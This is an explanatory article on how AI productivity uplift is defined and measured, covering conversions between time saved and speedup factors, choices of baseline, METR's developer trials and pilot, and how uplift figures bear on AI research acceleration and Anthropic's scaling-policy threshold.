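# How AI uplift is defined: time saved, throughput, added headcount and the pace of AI research

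## What an uplift figure compares

AI uplift is the amount by which AI tools increase what people get done. Authors usually give it as a multiple, so an uplift of 2x means that something about the work has doubled. They apply the term to office work in general and to AI research, where people use AI systems to build better ones. (In work on biological and cyber weapons, "uplift" means the help an AI gives an attacker.) Authors mean different things by 2x, and many do not specify what has doubled.

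Within a few months in 2026, estimates of AI's effect on work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ranged from about 1.5x to 8x. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gave a best guess of about 1.55x. The median respondent in a poll of Anthropic's research staff said around 4x, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave 8x for the amount of code a typical engineer adds to the company's codebase in a day. Part of this spread comes from disagreement about facts, but a good deal of it arises because the numbers measure different things.

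### A ratio and the choices behind it

Every uplift figure is a ratio between a world with AI and a world without it. For a team that uses AI today, people can observe only the first, so they have to estimate the second from an experiment, memory or a guess. The ratio has no definite meaning until someone specifies the quantity, the baseline, the set of tasks and the level.

The quantity compared might be the minutes a task takes, the number of reports a team finishes, the value of a day's work, or the rate at which a technology improves. These don't always change together. For example, a newspaper whose reporters write twice as fast won't necessarily sell twice as many copies.

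The baseline is the situation without AI. It can mean people who never had AI tools, or people who have just lost them and have let some old habits lapse. Redwood Research's post allows a third reading, in which staff keep only the AI of 2020. Authors also often use an earlier date as a stand-in. Anthropic's eightfold rise, for instance, compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. Some staff were already copying code out of chatbots in 2024, and the figure also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the company in between.

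The set of tasks matters because AI speeds up some work a lot and other work hardly at all, and people shift towards the work it speeds up. The Anthropic poll covered projects that staff would have worked on regardless of AI. A count of merged code covers everything engineers chose to write, including exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs that, by the company's account, nobody would otherwise have got round to.

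Uplift can be measured for a task, a person, an organization or a whole field. If AI lets a lawyer draft contracts in half the time, her work as a whole speeds up by less, because she also sits in meetings and appears in court. Her firm may gain even less if every contract still waits for the same partner's signature. Uplift therefore tends to be smaller at higher levels, although this isn't guaranteed, and a multiple measured on single tasks is a poor guide to an organization's uplift.

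### Four families of quantity

Most published figures belong to one of four families: time saved, throughput, labor equivalents and progress multipliers.

Time saved is the share of the no-AI time that a task no longer takes. Someone who used to spend an hour on a tax form and now spends half an hour saves 50%, which is a speedup factor of 2x. Experimenters can measure this by timing people, and the saving can be negative. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers down by 20%. The data came from February to June 2025, and the tools have changed a great deal since. METR's follow-up with newer tools gave an unreliable signal, mainly because more and more developers declined to take part if it meant working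 without AI.

A throughput multiplier compares units of output per period. If a bakery made 200 loaves a day with its old mixer and makes 300 with a new one, its throughput multiplier is 1.5x. At an AI company the units might be papers, experiments or merged code, which is code that has passed review and become part of the shared codebase. These counts are easy to get because the company's systems already record them, but they don't measure quality. The bakery's loaves may have got smaller, for example, and Anthropic itself thinks its 8x figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

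Labor equivalents express the benefit of AI as an amount of human work. For example, a new oven is worth two extra cooks to a restaurant if the restaurant would do equally well with the old oven and two more cooks. Redwood Research's post defines two such measures for an AI company. The serial labor multiplier is the factor by which everyone would have to work faster, without AI, for the company to be as productive as it is now. The parallel labor multiplier is the factor by which the company's staff would have to grow, without AI, to match its current productivity, if the new staff had the same mix of skills and knowledge as the present staff.

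Uplift measured in headcount differs from uplift measured in speed because adding people helps less than making the same people faster. A cook who works twice as fast finishes a dish in half the time, but two cooks sharing a pan often get in each other's way. Redwood Research regards a parallel multiplier (more people) as much less useful than a serial multiplier (faster people) of the same size. The same AI tools will therefore have a higher uplift figure in headcount than in speed, so "worth three times the staff" does not mean that everyone works three times as fast.

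A progress multiplier compares how quickly a technology, laboratory or field is improving with how quickly it would improve otherwise. Speeding up one task may raise that rate only slightly. If an architect's office draws plans in half the time, builders may still finish only a few more houses a year, because concrete sets no faster and there are no more cranes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a figure of this kind for Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The baseline is the company's own earlier pace, when staff already had some help from AI, so METR had to judge separately how much of the change AI had caused.

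In the same investigation, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Both this figure and the 1.9x could be accurate, because the 12x is people's estimate of their own output, while the 1.9x is the growth in test scores for the models that the whole company builds.

The share of work that AI does is often reported alongside uplift figures, but it is not one, because it doesn't compare work done with AI to work done without it. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Even if people write only a fifth of the code, they are not necessarily five times as productive, since they may spend a large part of their day telling the AI what to write and reading its output. According to Redwood Research's post, such shares are hard to convert into a speedup, and AI doing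 90% of the work can be far less useful than everybody working ten times as fast.

### What goes into AI research

Speeding up AI researchers speeds up AI progress by much less, because people are only one of the inputs to research. Another is computing power, which the field calls "compute". A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude, gains its abilities through training, in which computers adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until it does well on its training material. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months.

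Anthropic divides the human side of the work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Many experiments are small training runs, in which a team tests an idea for a better method on a small model before using it on a large one. Experiments and training both need chips, so a company with a limited stock has to divide it between experiment compute and training compute.

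Models improve through better methods and more training compute. Improvement in methods, called algorithmic progress, gives a more capable model for the same amount of compute.

AI assistance mainly affects labor and does not directly provide more chips. Claude writes code, and Anthropic claims that it can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, while large gaps remain in its judgment about which goals to pursue. If a team designs and codes its experiments twice as fast, the experiments may have to wait for the same machines, in which case algorithmic progress speeds up by less than the team does. According to Redwood Research, AI progress as a whole speeds up by even less, because part of it comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do little to enlarge. It therefore helps to distinguish the algorithmic progress multiplier, which covers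 only better methods, from the overall AI progress multiplier, which covers better methods and larger training runs together.

### Why developers and evaluators track the figure

Uplift figures for AI research interest more people than productivity figures for accountants do, because of a possible feedback loop. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if a company can hand much of its coding and experimenting to its AI, the next model would arrive sooner and do more of the work, so the one after that would arrive sooner still. Each round would also leave less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps build its successor. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and develop its successor by itself. An uplift figure from inside a laboratory is one of the few indications of how near that point is.

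Anthropic has tied a formal threshold to such a figure in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities. The policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an early warning, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. By the time it reaches that threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. The original wording referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic acknowledged when it revised the text that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities advance or researchers' productivity. In the revised policy, Anthropic specifies the first meaning and says the two are "not the same idea", a passage quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

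Redwood Research estimates that a company whose staff all worked four times as fast would still fall somewhat short of doubling the overall pace of AI progress. Such a company could be far above a threshold based on staff speed but just below one based on the overall pace of progress.

Outside evaluators use the same measure. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had not reached the threshold. After eleven weeks with the company's internal data, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that they had already reached the threshold. Five days after that review, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it now considered the threshold met. Zinner reports that Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models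 and on its overall rate of progress.

The definition of uplift also affects forecasts. The Redwood Research post was written because Anthropic had published its staff's 4x figure without making clear what they had been asked. If 4x had meant that every employee was in effect working four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, the post's median forecast for the arrival of an AI that can take over coding in AI research would have dropped from four years to about 1.3 years. The post considered that reading very unlikely, and a looser one would have changed the forecast far less.

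Few people can check these figures for themselves. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks grow, and that outsiders struggle to gauge it because most of the research happens inside the laboratories. METR had unusual access, but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public mostly sees the final multiple, so it is especially important to know what quantity is being multiplied.

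### One working day, many correct numbers

In a note on definitions of uplift, METR uses a small example to show the choices involved. A software engineer spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests. A pull request is a package of code changes that colleagues review before it joins the shared codebase. Without AI, each document and each pull request takes an hour, and the engineer completes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but does not change the time for a document.

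These facts support several correct answers to "how much uplift does this engineer get?", depending on the quantity, baseline, set of tasks and level being compared. The comparison could cover pull requests alone or all eight items that used to fill the day. The engineer might do the same work as before and stop early, or keep to eight hours and write more pull requests, as METR assumes. In the second case, the figure also depends on whether the additional pull requests are worth as much as the first four. An employer might prefer to know how many extra engineers without AI would make up the difference, and a research director whether the whole project will finish sooner.

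The example simplifies by giving the time every item takes without AI. At a real company, someone has to estimate that time, often for work that no one there has done without AI for months.

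## Converting between time saved, percentages and speedup factors

A pull request takes the engineer 60 minutes without AI and 30 minutes with it. An author could correctly describe that change as a 50% time saving, a 2x speedup or a 100% rise in output per hour. A reader can calculate the other two from any one of these numbers.

If AI saves half of the time on a task, the task still takes the other half. The speedup factor is the old time divided by the new time, so:

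speedup factor = 1 / (1 − share saved)

Rearranging this gives the conversion in the other direction:

share saved = 1 − 1 / speedup factor

The increase in output per hour leaves out the 1x that the person could already do:

increase in output per hour = speedup factor − 1

The same formulas cover slowdowns. If the pull request took 75 minutes with AI, the share of time saved would be −25%, the speedup factor would be 0.8x, and output per hour would fall by 20%.

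| Share of time saved | A one-hour task now takes | Speedup factor | Increase in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 minutes | 1.11x | 11% |
| 20% | 48 minutes | 1.25x | 25% |
| 33% (one third) | 40 minutes | 1.5x | 50% |
| 50% | 30 minutes | 2x | 100% |
| 67% (two thirds) | 20 minutes | 3x | 200% |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 5x | 400% |
| 90% | 6 minutes | 10x | 900% |
| 95% | 3 minutes | 20x | 1,900% |

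The percentage increase in output equals the percentage of time saved multiplied by the speedup factor. For small savings the two percentages are almost the same, so confusing them does little harm. Saving 10% of the time, for example, raises output by about 11%. At 50% saved, the increase in output is twice the saving, and at 90% it is ten times the saving.

### Wording errors

Suppose a company says its software makes people "50% faster". Some readers will take this to mean that a task takes half the time, which is a 2x speedup. Others will take it to mean that people do 50% more work per hour, which is a 1.5x speedup and saves only a third of the time. "50% more productive" normally has the second meaning. A manager who read it as a 50% time saving would allow six weeks for a twelve-week project that would really take eight.

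The word "faster" can also inflate a figure. If a tool halves the time a task takes, people work "200% as fast", or at 2x speed. Shortening this to "200% faster" changes the literal meaning to 3x, because it adds 200% to the original speed. Averaging the speedup factors of several tasks can also turn a 50% time saving into a threefold speedup, without any error of wording. Above 100%, "faster" can refer only to speed, since nobody can save more than all of the time.

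These two cases are invented, but *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a real one. The researchers recruited 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and gave about half of them GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as people type. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71.17 minutes on average and the others took 160.89. That is 55.8% less time, a speedup of 2.26x, or a 126% increase in output per hour. The abstract describes the result as "55.8% faster", and the discussion section calls it a 55.8% increase in productivity. Read literally, a 55.8% increase is a speedup of only 1.56x, so the wording understates the result.

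The same ambiguity affects a comparison later in the paper. Participants estimated on average that Copilot raised their productivity by 35%, and Peng and colleagues treat this as an underestimate of the measured 55.8%. That comparison works if the participants meant 35% less time. If they meant 35% more output, the comparable measured figure is 126%, and they underestimated the tool's effect by far more than Peng and colleagues report.

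"Times longer" causes similar trouble. In late 2026 OpenAI reported on a survey of 251 scientists who used ChatGPT. According to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*, the scientists estimated that research programming without AI took "almost three times longer", which literally means nearly 4x as long. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT* (2026), an Arabic report on the same survey, puts it at about 3x as long. The scientists probably meant 3x, because many people say "three times longer" when they mean "three times as long".

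METR (2026) analyzed transcripts of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and estimated a "time savings factor" of about 1.5x to 13x for seven of its own technical staff. Despite its name, this factor is a ratio of times, not a share of time saved. It corresponds to saving between 33% and 92% of the time on the tasks where staff used the tool.

### Why errors grow at high savings

An estimate that AI saves 90% of the time on a task implies a speedup factor of 10x. If the true saving is 85%, the factor is only 6.7x, and if it is 95%, the factor is 20x. So an error of five percentage points in either direction produces a threefold range. The same error around a 20% saving matters much less, since it moves the factor from 1.25x to 1.18x or 1.33x.

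The speedup factor is the original time divided by the time that remains, so when little time remains, a small change in the saving changes the factor a lot. An hour-long task with a 90% saving takes six minutes. Saving another three minutes doubles the factor, although those three minutes are only a twentieth of the original hour. For small errors, the error in the factor is roughly the error in the share of time saved multiplied by the square of the factor. An error of one percentage point changes a 2x factor by about 0.04x and a 10x factor by about 1x.

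The Copilot trial shows how much this can matter. Peng and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89% for the time saved, which is equivalent to a speedup of 1.27x to 9.1x. Their result of 55.8% is near the middle of the percentage range, but the equivalent 2.26x is close to the bottom of the speedup range.

The size of the error also depends on what people estimated. If they measured the time with AI and guessed the time without it, a guess that is 20% too high makes the speedup factor 20% too high, whether the factor is 2x or 20x. Asking people for the percentage saved is riskier when savings are large, because few people can tell a 90% saving from a 95% one. Asking for the two times and dividing them afterwards is safer.

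### Hours saved per week

Many surveys ask how many hours a week AI saves. To convert the answer into a speedup factor, the analyst needs to know the length of the working week and whether that length is the time worked with AI or the time the same work would take without it.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and several universities, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly 7 hours a week on average. If their week would have been 40 hours without AI, the same work now takes 33 hours, and the speedup is 40/33, or 1.21x. If they now work 40 hours and the same work would have taken 47 without AI, the speedup is 47/40, or 1.18x.

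The scientists put most of the time back into research, but this does not show which calculation is right. One scientist might finish what used to be 40 hours of work in 33 and spend the other seven on new experiments. Another might judge that everything she did in a 40-hour week would have taken 47 hours without AI. Both work 40 hours and could truthfully say that AI saves them seven. The paper's abstract describes the result only as a saving of nearly 7 hours per week, which fits either case.

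Which calculation applies usually depends on the question people answered. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) defined speed by how long people's tasks would have taken them without AI. The second calculation applies here because the question starts from the work they do now. The first would apply to a question about how much less time last year's duties take. With seven hours saved, the two calculations give similar results, but with 20 hours saved, the first gives 2x (40/20) and the second gives 1.5x (60/40).

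It is also unclear whether people have already subtracted the time they spend checking the AI's work. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu saying that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If a scientist reports saving seven hours without subtracting a quarter of that for checking, the real saving is about 5.25 hours, and the speedup falls from 1.21x to 1.15x. Researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so frequent users of AI may also be overrepresented.

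The gap is wider in a survey of 6,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Australia by the Work AI Institute, which the AI company Glean sponsors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026), workers reported saving about 11 hours a week, while spending more than six on checking AI output, fixing mistakes and rerunning requests. Assuming a 40-hour week without AI, the speedup is 1.38x if the 11 hours already exclude that time, and below 1.15x if it still has to be subtracted. Paul Leonardi, a co-author of the study, said that most people don't realize how much time they spend working on the tools to get the savings they claim, which points towards the lower figure.

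A better question lets employees report that AI slowed them down. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026) describes a company survey that asked employees how many hours an AI tool had saved or lost them in the past week, with negative numbers allowed. The answers are still their own estimates, and only about 16% of the staff responded.

### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR found that AI slowed open-source programmers down. The result is now out of date, as METR (2026) believes that developers are probably faster with newer tools.

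Sixteen developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When METR allowed AI, developers could use any tools they chose, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked on each task, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

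Developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not inflate the result by producing longer code or more small changes. METR also paid them by the hour, not by the task, so they had little reason to rush or split up their work.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The speedup factor was therefore 1/1.19, or 0.84x, meaning developers worked at 84% of their normal speed. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, a 1.32x speedup, and after finishing they still believed it had cut the time by 20%, a 1.25x speedup. Outside experts were further off, with economists forecasting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

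Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers thought AI might well speed up people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Why the trial used logarithms

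Equal slowdowns and speedups give different percentage changes in time. If AI doubles the time a task takes, the time rises by 100%, but if AI halves it, the time falls by only 50%, even though one change exactly undoes the other. The time can rise by any percentage but can't fall by more than 100%.

Logarithms remove this unevenness because they turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69 and that of one half is −0.69, so doubling and halving are equally far from zero, which represents no change. The 19% slowdown is +0.17 on this scale, and the developers' forecast of 24% less time is −0.27. The difference of about 0.45 converts back to a factor of 1.57, so relative to tasks without AI, tasks with AI took 57% longer than the developers had expected.

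To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to the tasks:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + ε

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and β is how much AI changes the logarithm of the time. The constant α sets the general level, δ shows how closely actual times followed the forecasts, and ε is the variation the equation leaves unexplained. To turn β back into a ratio of times, the researchers raised e (about 2.718) to the power β. A β of about 0.17 gives 1.19, and subtracting 1 gives the 19%. The 1.19 equals the ratio of average times as long as the unexplained variation doesn't depend on whether AI was available.

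The forecast in the equation adjusts for how hard each task was. The tasks that the coin flips assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, and developers expected them to take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the rest. Comparing average times without this adjustment gives a slowdown of 34%.

The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. The 19% result is 17 points above the lower end and 20 points below the upper end, but on the logarithmic scale it lies exactly in the middle. In speedup factors, the interval runs from 0.72x to 0.98x.

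### Signs and the word "speedup"

Becker and colleagues use "speedup" to mean a reduction in time, though they acknowledge in a footnote that this is a mild abuse of language because the word refers to a rate. Their "speedup of 24%" means tasks take 24% less time, which is a 32% increase in speed. In the paper's main measure, −50% means tasks take half as long. But in the instructions to the expert forecasters, a "−50% speedup" means tasks take twice as long, and a "100% speedup" means they take half as long.

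When METR reported new raw data in 2026 on some of the developers from its first trial, it gave "a speedup of -18%", meaning that tasks took 18% less time with AI, or 1.22x. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, seems to misread this as a slowdown, since it describes the estimate for these developers as essentially unchanged from the first trial. The estimate had moved from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time. Reporting both times, such as 60 minutes without AI and 49 minutes with it, would avoid this confusion.

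## Choosing what "without AI" means

The engineer's pull request takes 30 minutes with AI and an hour without it. Anyone can time the 30 minutes, but the hour depends on what "without AI" means, and authors use at least five meanings. The table applies each of them to the same pull request, with invented times.

| Baseline | What someone might use it to find out | Time for the pull request | Speedup factor with AI at 30 minutes |
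|---|---|---|---|
| The same engineer, without AI today | What the team would lose if AI disappeared tomorrow | 75 minutes | 2.5x |
| The same engineer with the tools of 2021 | How much AI has changed the work since then | 60 minutes | 2x |
| The same engineer with last year's model | What the newer model adds | 45 minutes | 1.5x |
| An expert's estimate of the time without AI | Roughly how much human work the AI replaced, when nobody has done the task by hand | 80 minutes | 2.7x |
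| The time that the team's earlier trend predicts | Whether the team is improving faster than it used to | 50 minutes | 1.7x |

An honest author could therefore report anything from 1.5x to 2.7x for the same half hour of work.

### How each baseline bends the figure

An engineer who loses AI today may need 75 minutes for a job that took her an hour in 2021, because she is out of practice. Her team may also have stopped writing guides, or let the codebase grow too large for anyone to read without AI. Performance without AI today is the right baseline for a company that wants to know how much it depends on AI, but using it overstates how much AI has raised output since 2021.

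Direct evidence that people lose skills in this way is thin. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic* (2026), 25% of users aged 18 to 24 in an Anthropic study said they had lost some skill, compared with 7% of those over 45. These were general users reporting on their own skills, and the study had no comparison group. Anthropic says it cannot attribute the young users' declining confidence in their abilities to AI.

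The length of the ban also matters, because people relearn old habits over a year without AI but not over an afternoon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would trade to keep the most advanced coding agents (AI systems that write and run code by themselves) for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Three months is too short for a team to reorganize around working by hand, so the answers probably include some of the disruption of adjusting. Researchers who assumed they would keep older AI tools were valuing only the difference between those tools and the newest agents.

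Comparing the present with 2021 avoids the problem of lost habits, but the tools of 2021 already contained some AI. Programmers had software that completed their lines of code, and GitHub released an early version of Copilot that year. If such tools cut the engineer's time from 66 minutes to 60, her uplift over no AI is 2.2x, and the 2x in the table is uplift over early AI. The engineer has also gained five years of experience since 2021, and her project has probably grown, so comparing the two dates mixes these changes with the effect of AI. An analyst could instead imagine today's team with the tools of 2021 and enough time to get used to them. This is closer to what most people mean by "without AI", but nobody can observe such a team.

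Last year's model is a much easier baseline to test, because people will usually agree to use it. But the resulting figure measures only one year's improvement. A company that reports 1.5x over the previous year's model three years in a row has gained about 3.4x in total, because the yearly gains multiply. People also adapt to each model. An engineer who now hands whole features to an agent may do worse with last year's model than she did last year, at least until she goes back to giving it smaller jobs.

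When nobody has done a task by hand, someone has to estimate how long it would have taken. OpenAI sorts research tasks by such estimates. It reports that its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the time estimates were 50% too high, the tasks in the shorter group would really take between 80 minutes and two hours 40 minutes, and the agents would be less capable than the labels suggest. Averaging over many tasks cancels random errors in the estimates but not a shared tendency to guess high or low. METR faced this problem when it used 5,305 transcripts of its staff's work with Claude Code to set an upper bound on the productivity gain.

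Estimates of human time are more reliable for ranking tasks than for setting a baseline. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) notes that developers' advance estimates of their time without AI correlate well with the time the tasks actually took. That correlation would hold even if every developer guessed 50% too high, but a speedup factor calculated from those guesses would also be 50% too high. Such an error does little harm in METR's trials, which take the baseline from tasks that people did without AI.

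If a team's records go back far enough, an analyst can use the trend from before AI as the baseline. If pull requests had been getting quicker for years before AI, the trend might predict 50 minutes today, and the comparison would no longer count improvements that were coming anyway as effects of AI. It would still count the effects of anything else that changed after the trend ended, such as a better testing system. The result also depends on which records the analyst uses to draw the trend line. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's figure for Anthropic's acceleration runs from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models.

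### METR's late-2025 trial

A randomized trial can measure the time without AI directly, as long as people agree to work without it. METR's first trial, which used AI tools from early 2025, met this condition. The follow-up trial met it only partly, and in February 2026 Becker and colleagues announced that they would change the design.

The second trial began in August 2025. Fifty-seven open-source developers, with a median of ten years' experience, submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a more varied set of projects, some smaller and newer. As in the first trial, a random draw decided whether developers could use AI for each task.

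METR estimated that AI saved the ten returning developers 18% of their time (1.22x), with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more (1.61x to 0.92x). For the new developers, it estimated a 4% saving (1.04x), with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more (1.18x to 0.92x). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

METR thinks these estimates are probably lower bounds, because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing. A growing share of developers said they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Another avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours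 but that would take 20 hours without it.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI cuts seven of them to 50 minutes and the other three to 15 minutes. All ten take 395 minutes with AI instead of 600, a speedup of 1.52x. If the developer keeps the three most improved tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure only the other seven and calculate 1.2x. The random assignment still works, and 1.2x is correct for those seven tasks, but it understates the speedup across all ten.

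"Lower bound" here refers to the direction of the bias. An estimate from ten developers, with an interval that includes a slowdown, could still be too high by chance. METR also says selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing minority includes the most active AI users, who may matter most to anyone studying AI companies.

METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the effect, and that its cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour contributed.

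Other problems arose after randomization. Some developers were less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If developers gave up on the tasks that were most painful to do by hand, the remaining no-AI times are too short and the speedup looks too small. Developers who used agents also found it hard to report how long tasks took, because they often did unrelated work while the agent ran. Some said that the quality of the result, or the amount of documentation and testing, differed between the two conditions, which would mean the two times are for somewhat different work.

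TFD used METR's published data to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. Overall, AI cut task time by 6%. It cut time by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The developer with the largest estimated gain saved 25%. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing half resembled those with the largest gains in the data. This gave a saving of about 20%, or a speedup of 1.25x.

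TFD chose these assumptions to favor a large speedup and does not offer 20% as a best guess. The assumption that half of the tasks were missing does look generous, since METR reported that up to half of the developers withheld some tasks, and those could be a much smaller share of all tasks. But the missing tasks may be unlike any in the data. AI saves 90% of the time on a job that takes two hours with it and 20 without it, and no adjustment based on the submitted tasks can show how common such jobs are.

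METR listed several ways to redesign the study. Short, intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition. Assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it would stop them from holding back particular tasks. However, more developers would refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. METR could also give everyone the same task, so participants couldn't choose what to submit.

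### METR's November 2026 pilot

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which no group worked without AI. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts an existing model to a particular purpose. METR scored participants by how fast the script ran at the end.

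Rather than simply comparing the two groups' final scripts, METR measured how long people with Fable 5 took to match the performance that people with Opus 4.6 had reached after eight hours. Matching it took roughly 4.4 hours of active human work, so Fable 5 gave a speedup of about 1.8x (8 / 4.4) over Opus 4.6.

Comparing how long each group takes to reach an equal result avoids a problem in the late-2025 trial, where the work might have been better in one condition than in the other. It also measures directly how much researcher time the better model is worth, as in 4.4 hours against eight. That is hard to judge from one script running 30% faster than another.

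The 1.8x still depends on the target METR chose. Early improvements to a slow script are often easier to find than later ones, so the ratio could differ at the level Opus 4.6 users had reached after two hours. Active human time also leaves out time the AI worked alone. If Fable 5 spent longer running unattended, the project as a whole would have sped up by less than 1.8x. A script with a single measurable score suits current models well, so the gap between the two models might be smaller on research where people have to decide what counts as an improvement.

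METR calls the study a pilot and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its research posts. The study's main contribution is its method, which METR can repeat with each new model without asking anyone to give up AI.

The pilot measured Fable 5's uplift over Opus 4.6, so it does not show how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people three times as fast at this task as they are without AI, Fable 5 would make them more than five times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.8 times their speed without AI, Fable 5 would make them only about 1.5 times as fast.

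### Multiplying uplift figures

To get from uplift over an older model to uplift over no AI, an analyst can chain two speedup factors:

no-AI time / new-model time = (no-AI time / old-model time) × (old-model time / new-model time)

A new model's uplift over an old one can be multiplied by the old model's uplift over no AI, because the old model's time cancels. Suppose a researcher without AI would need 12 hours (an invented figure) to make METR's script as fast as Opus 4.6 users made it in eight. Opus 4.6 then gives an uplift of 12/8, or 1.5x, over no AI. Multiplying that by the pilot's 1.8x for Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 gives about 2.7x, the same as dividing 12 hours by the 4.4 that Fable 5 users took. Adding the gains of 50% and 80% would give only 2.3x, which is wrong because Fable 5's gain applies to people who were already working 1.5 times as fast.

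In a comparison by Anthropic, two teams of people, one with Claude and one without, completed the same four tasks, and Anthropic later had its model Opus 4.7 do them alone. The team without Claude took 361 minutes, the team with Claude took 181, and Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds. The team with Claude was about 2.0 times as fast as the team without it, and Opus 4.7 was 18.9 times as fast as the team with Claude. Because all three times cover the same four tasks, these ratios can be multiplied to give 37.7x, the speedup of Opus 4.7 over the team without Claude. However, 37.7x does not measure how much AI helps a person, since no person was working in the fastest case. Part of the 2.0x may also reflect who was on which team, since there was only one team in each condition.

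The old-model time cancels only if it is the same in both ratios, and it differs when the two comparisons use different levels of quality. Suppose researchers without AI get the script to a modest speed in eight hours, and people with Opus 4.6 reach that speed in four. An analyst might multiply this 2x by the pilot's 1.8x and report 3.6x. But METR measured the 1.8x at the higher level that Opus 4.6 users reached after eight hours. If people would need 20 hours to reach that level without AI, Opus 4.6's uplift there is 2.5x, and the correct product is about 4.5x. At the modest speed, if Fable 5 users needed three hours, the uplift over no AI would be 8/3, or about 2.7x, so 3.6x is wrong at both levels.

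Avoiding this error requires knowing how long people without AI take to reach several levels of quality, but this data is scarce. METR (2026) notes that most benchmarks of AI research skill report either no human result or only the score people reach after 8 or 40 hours. A single human score can support a chain at that score, but not at the higher level a newer model reaches.

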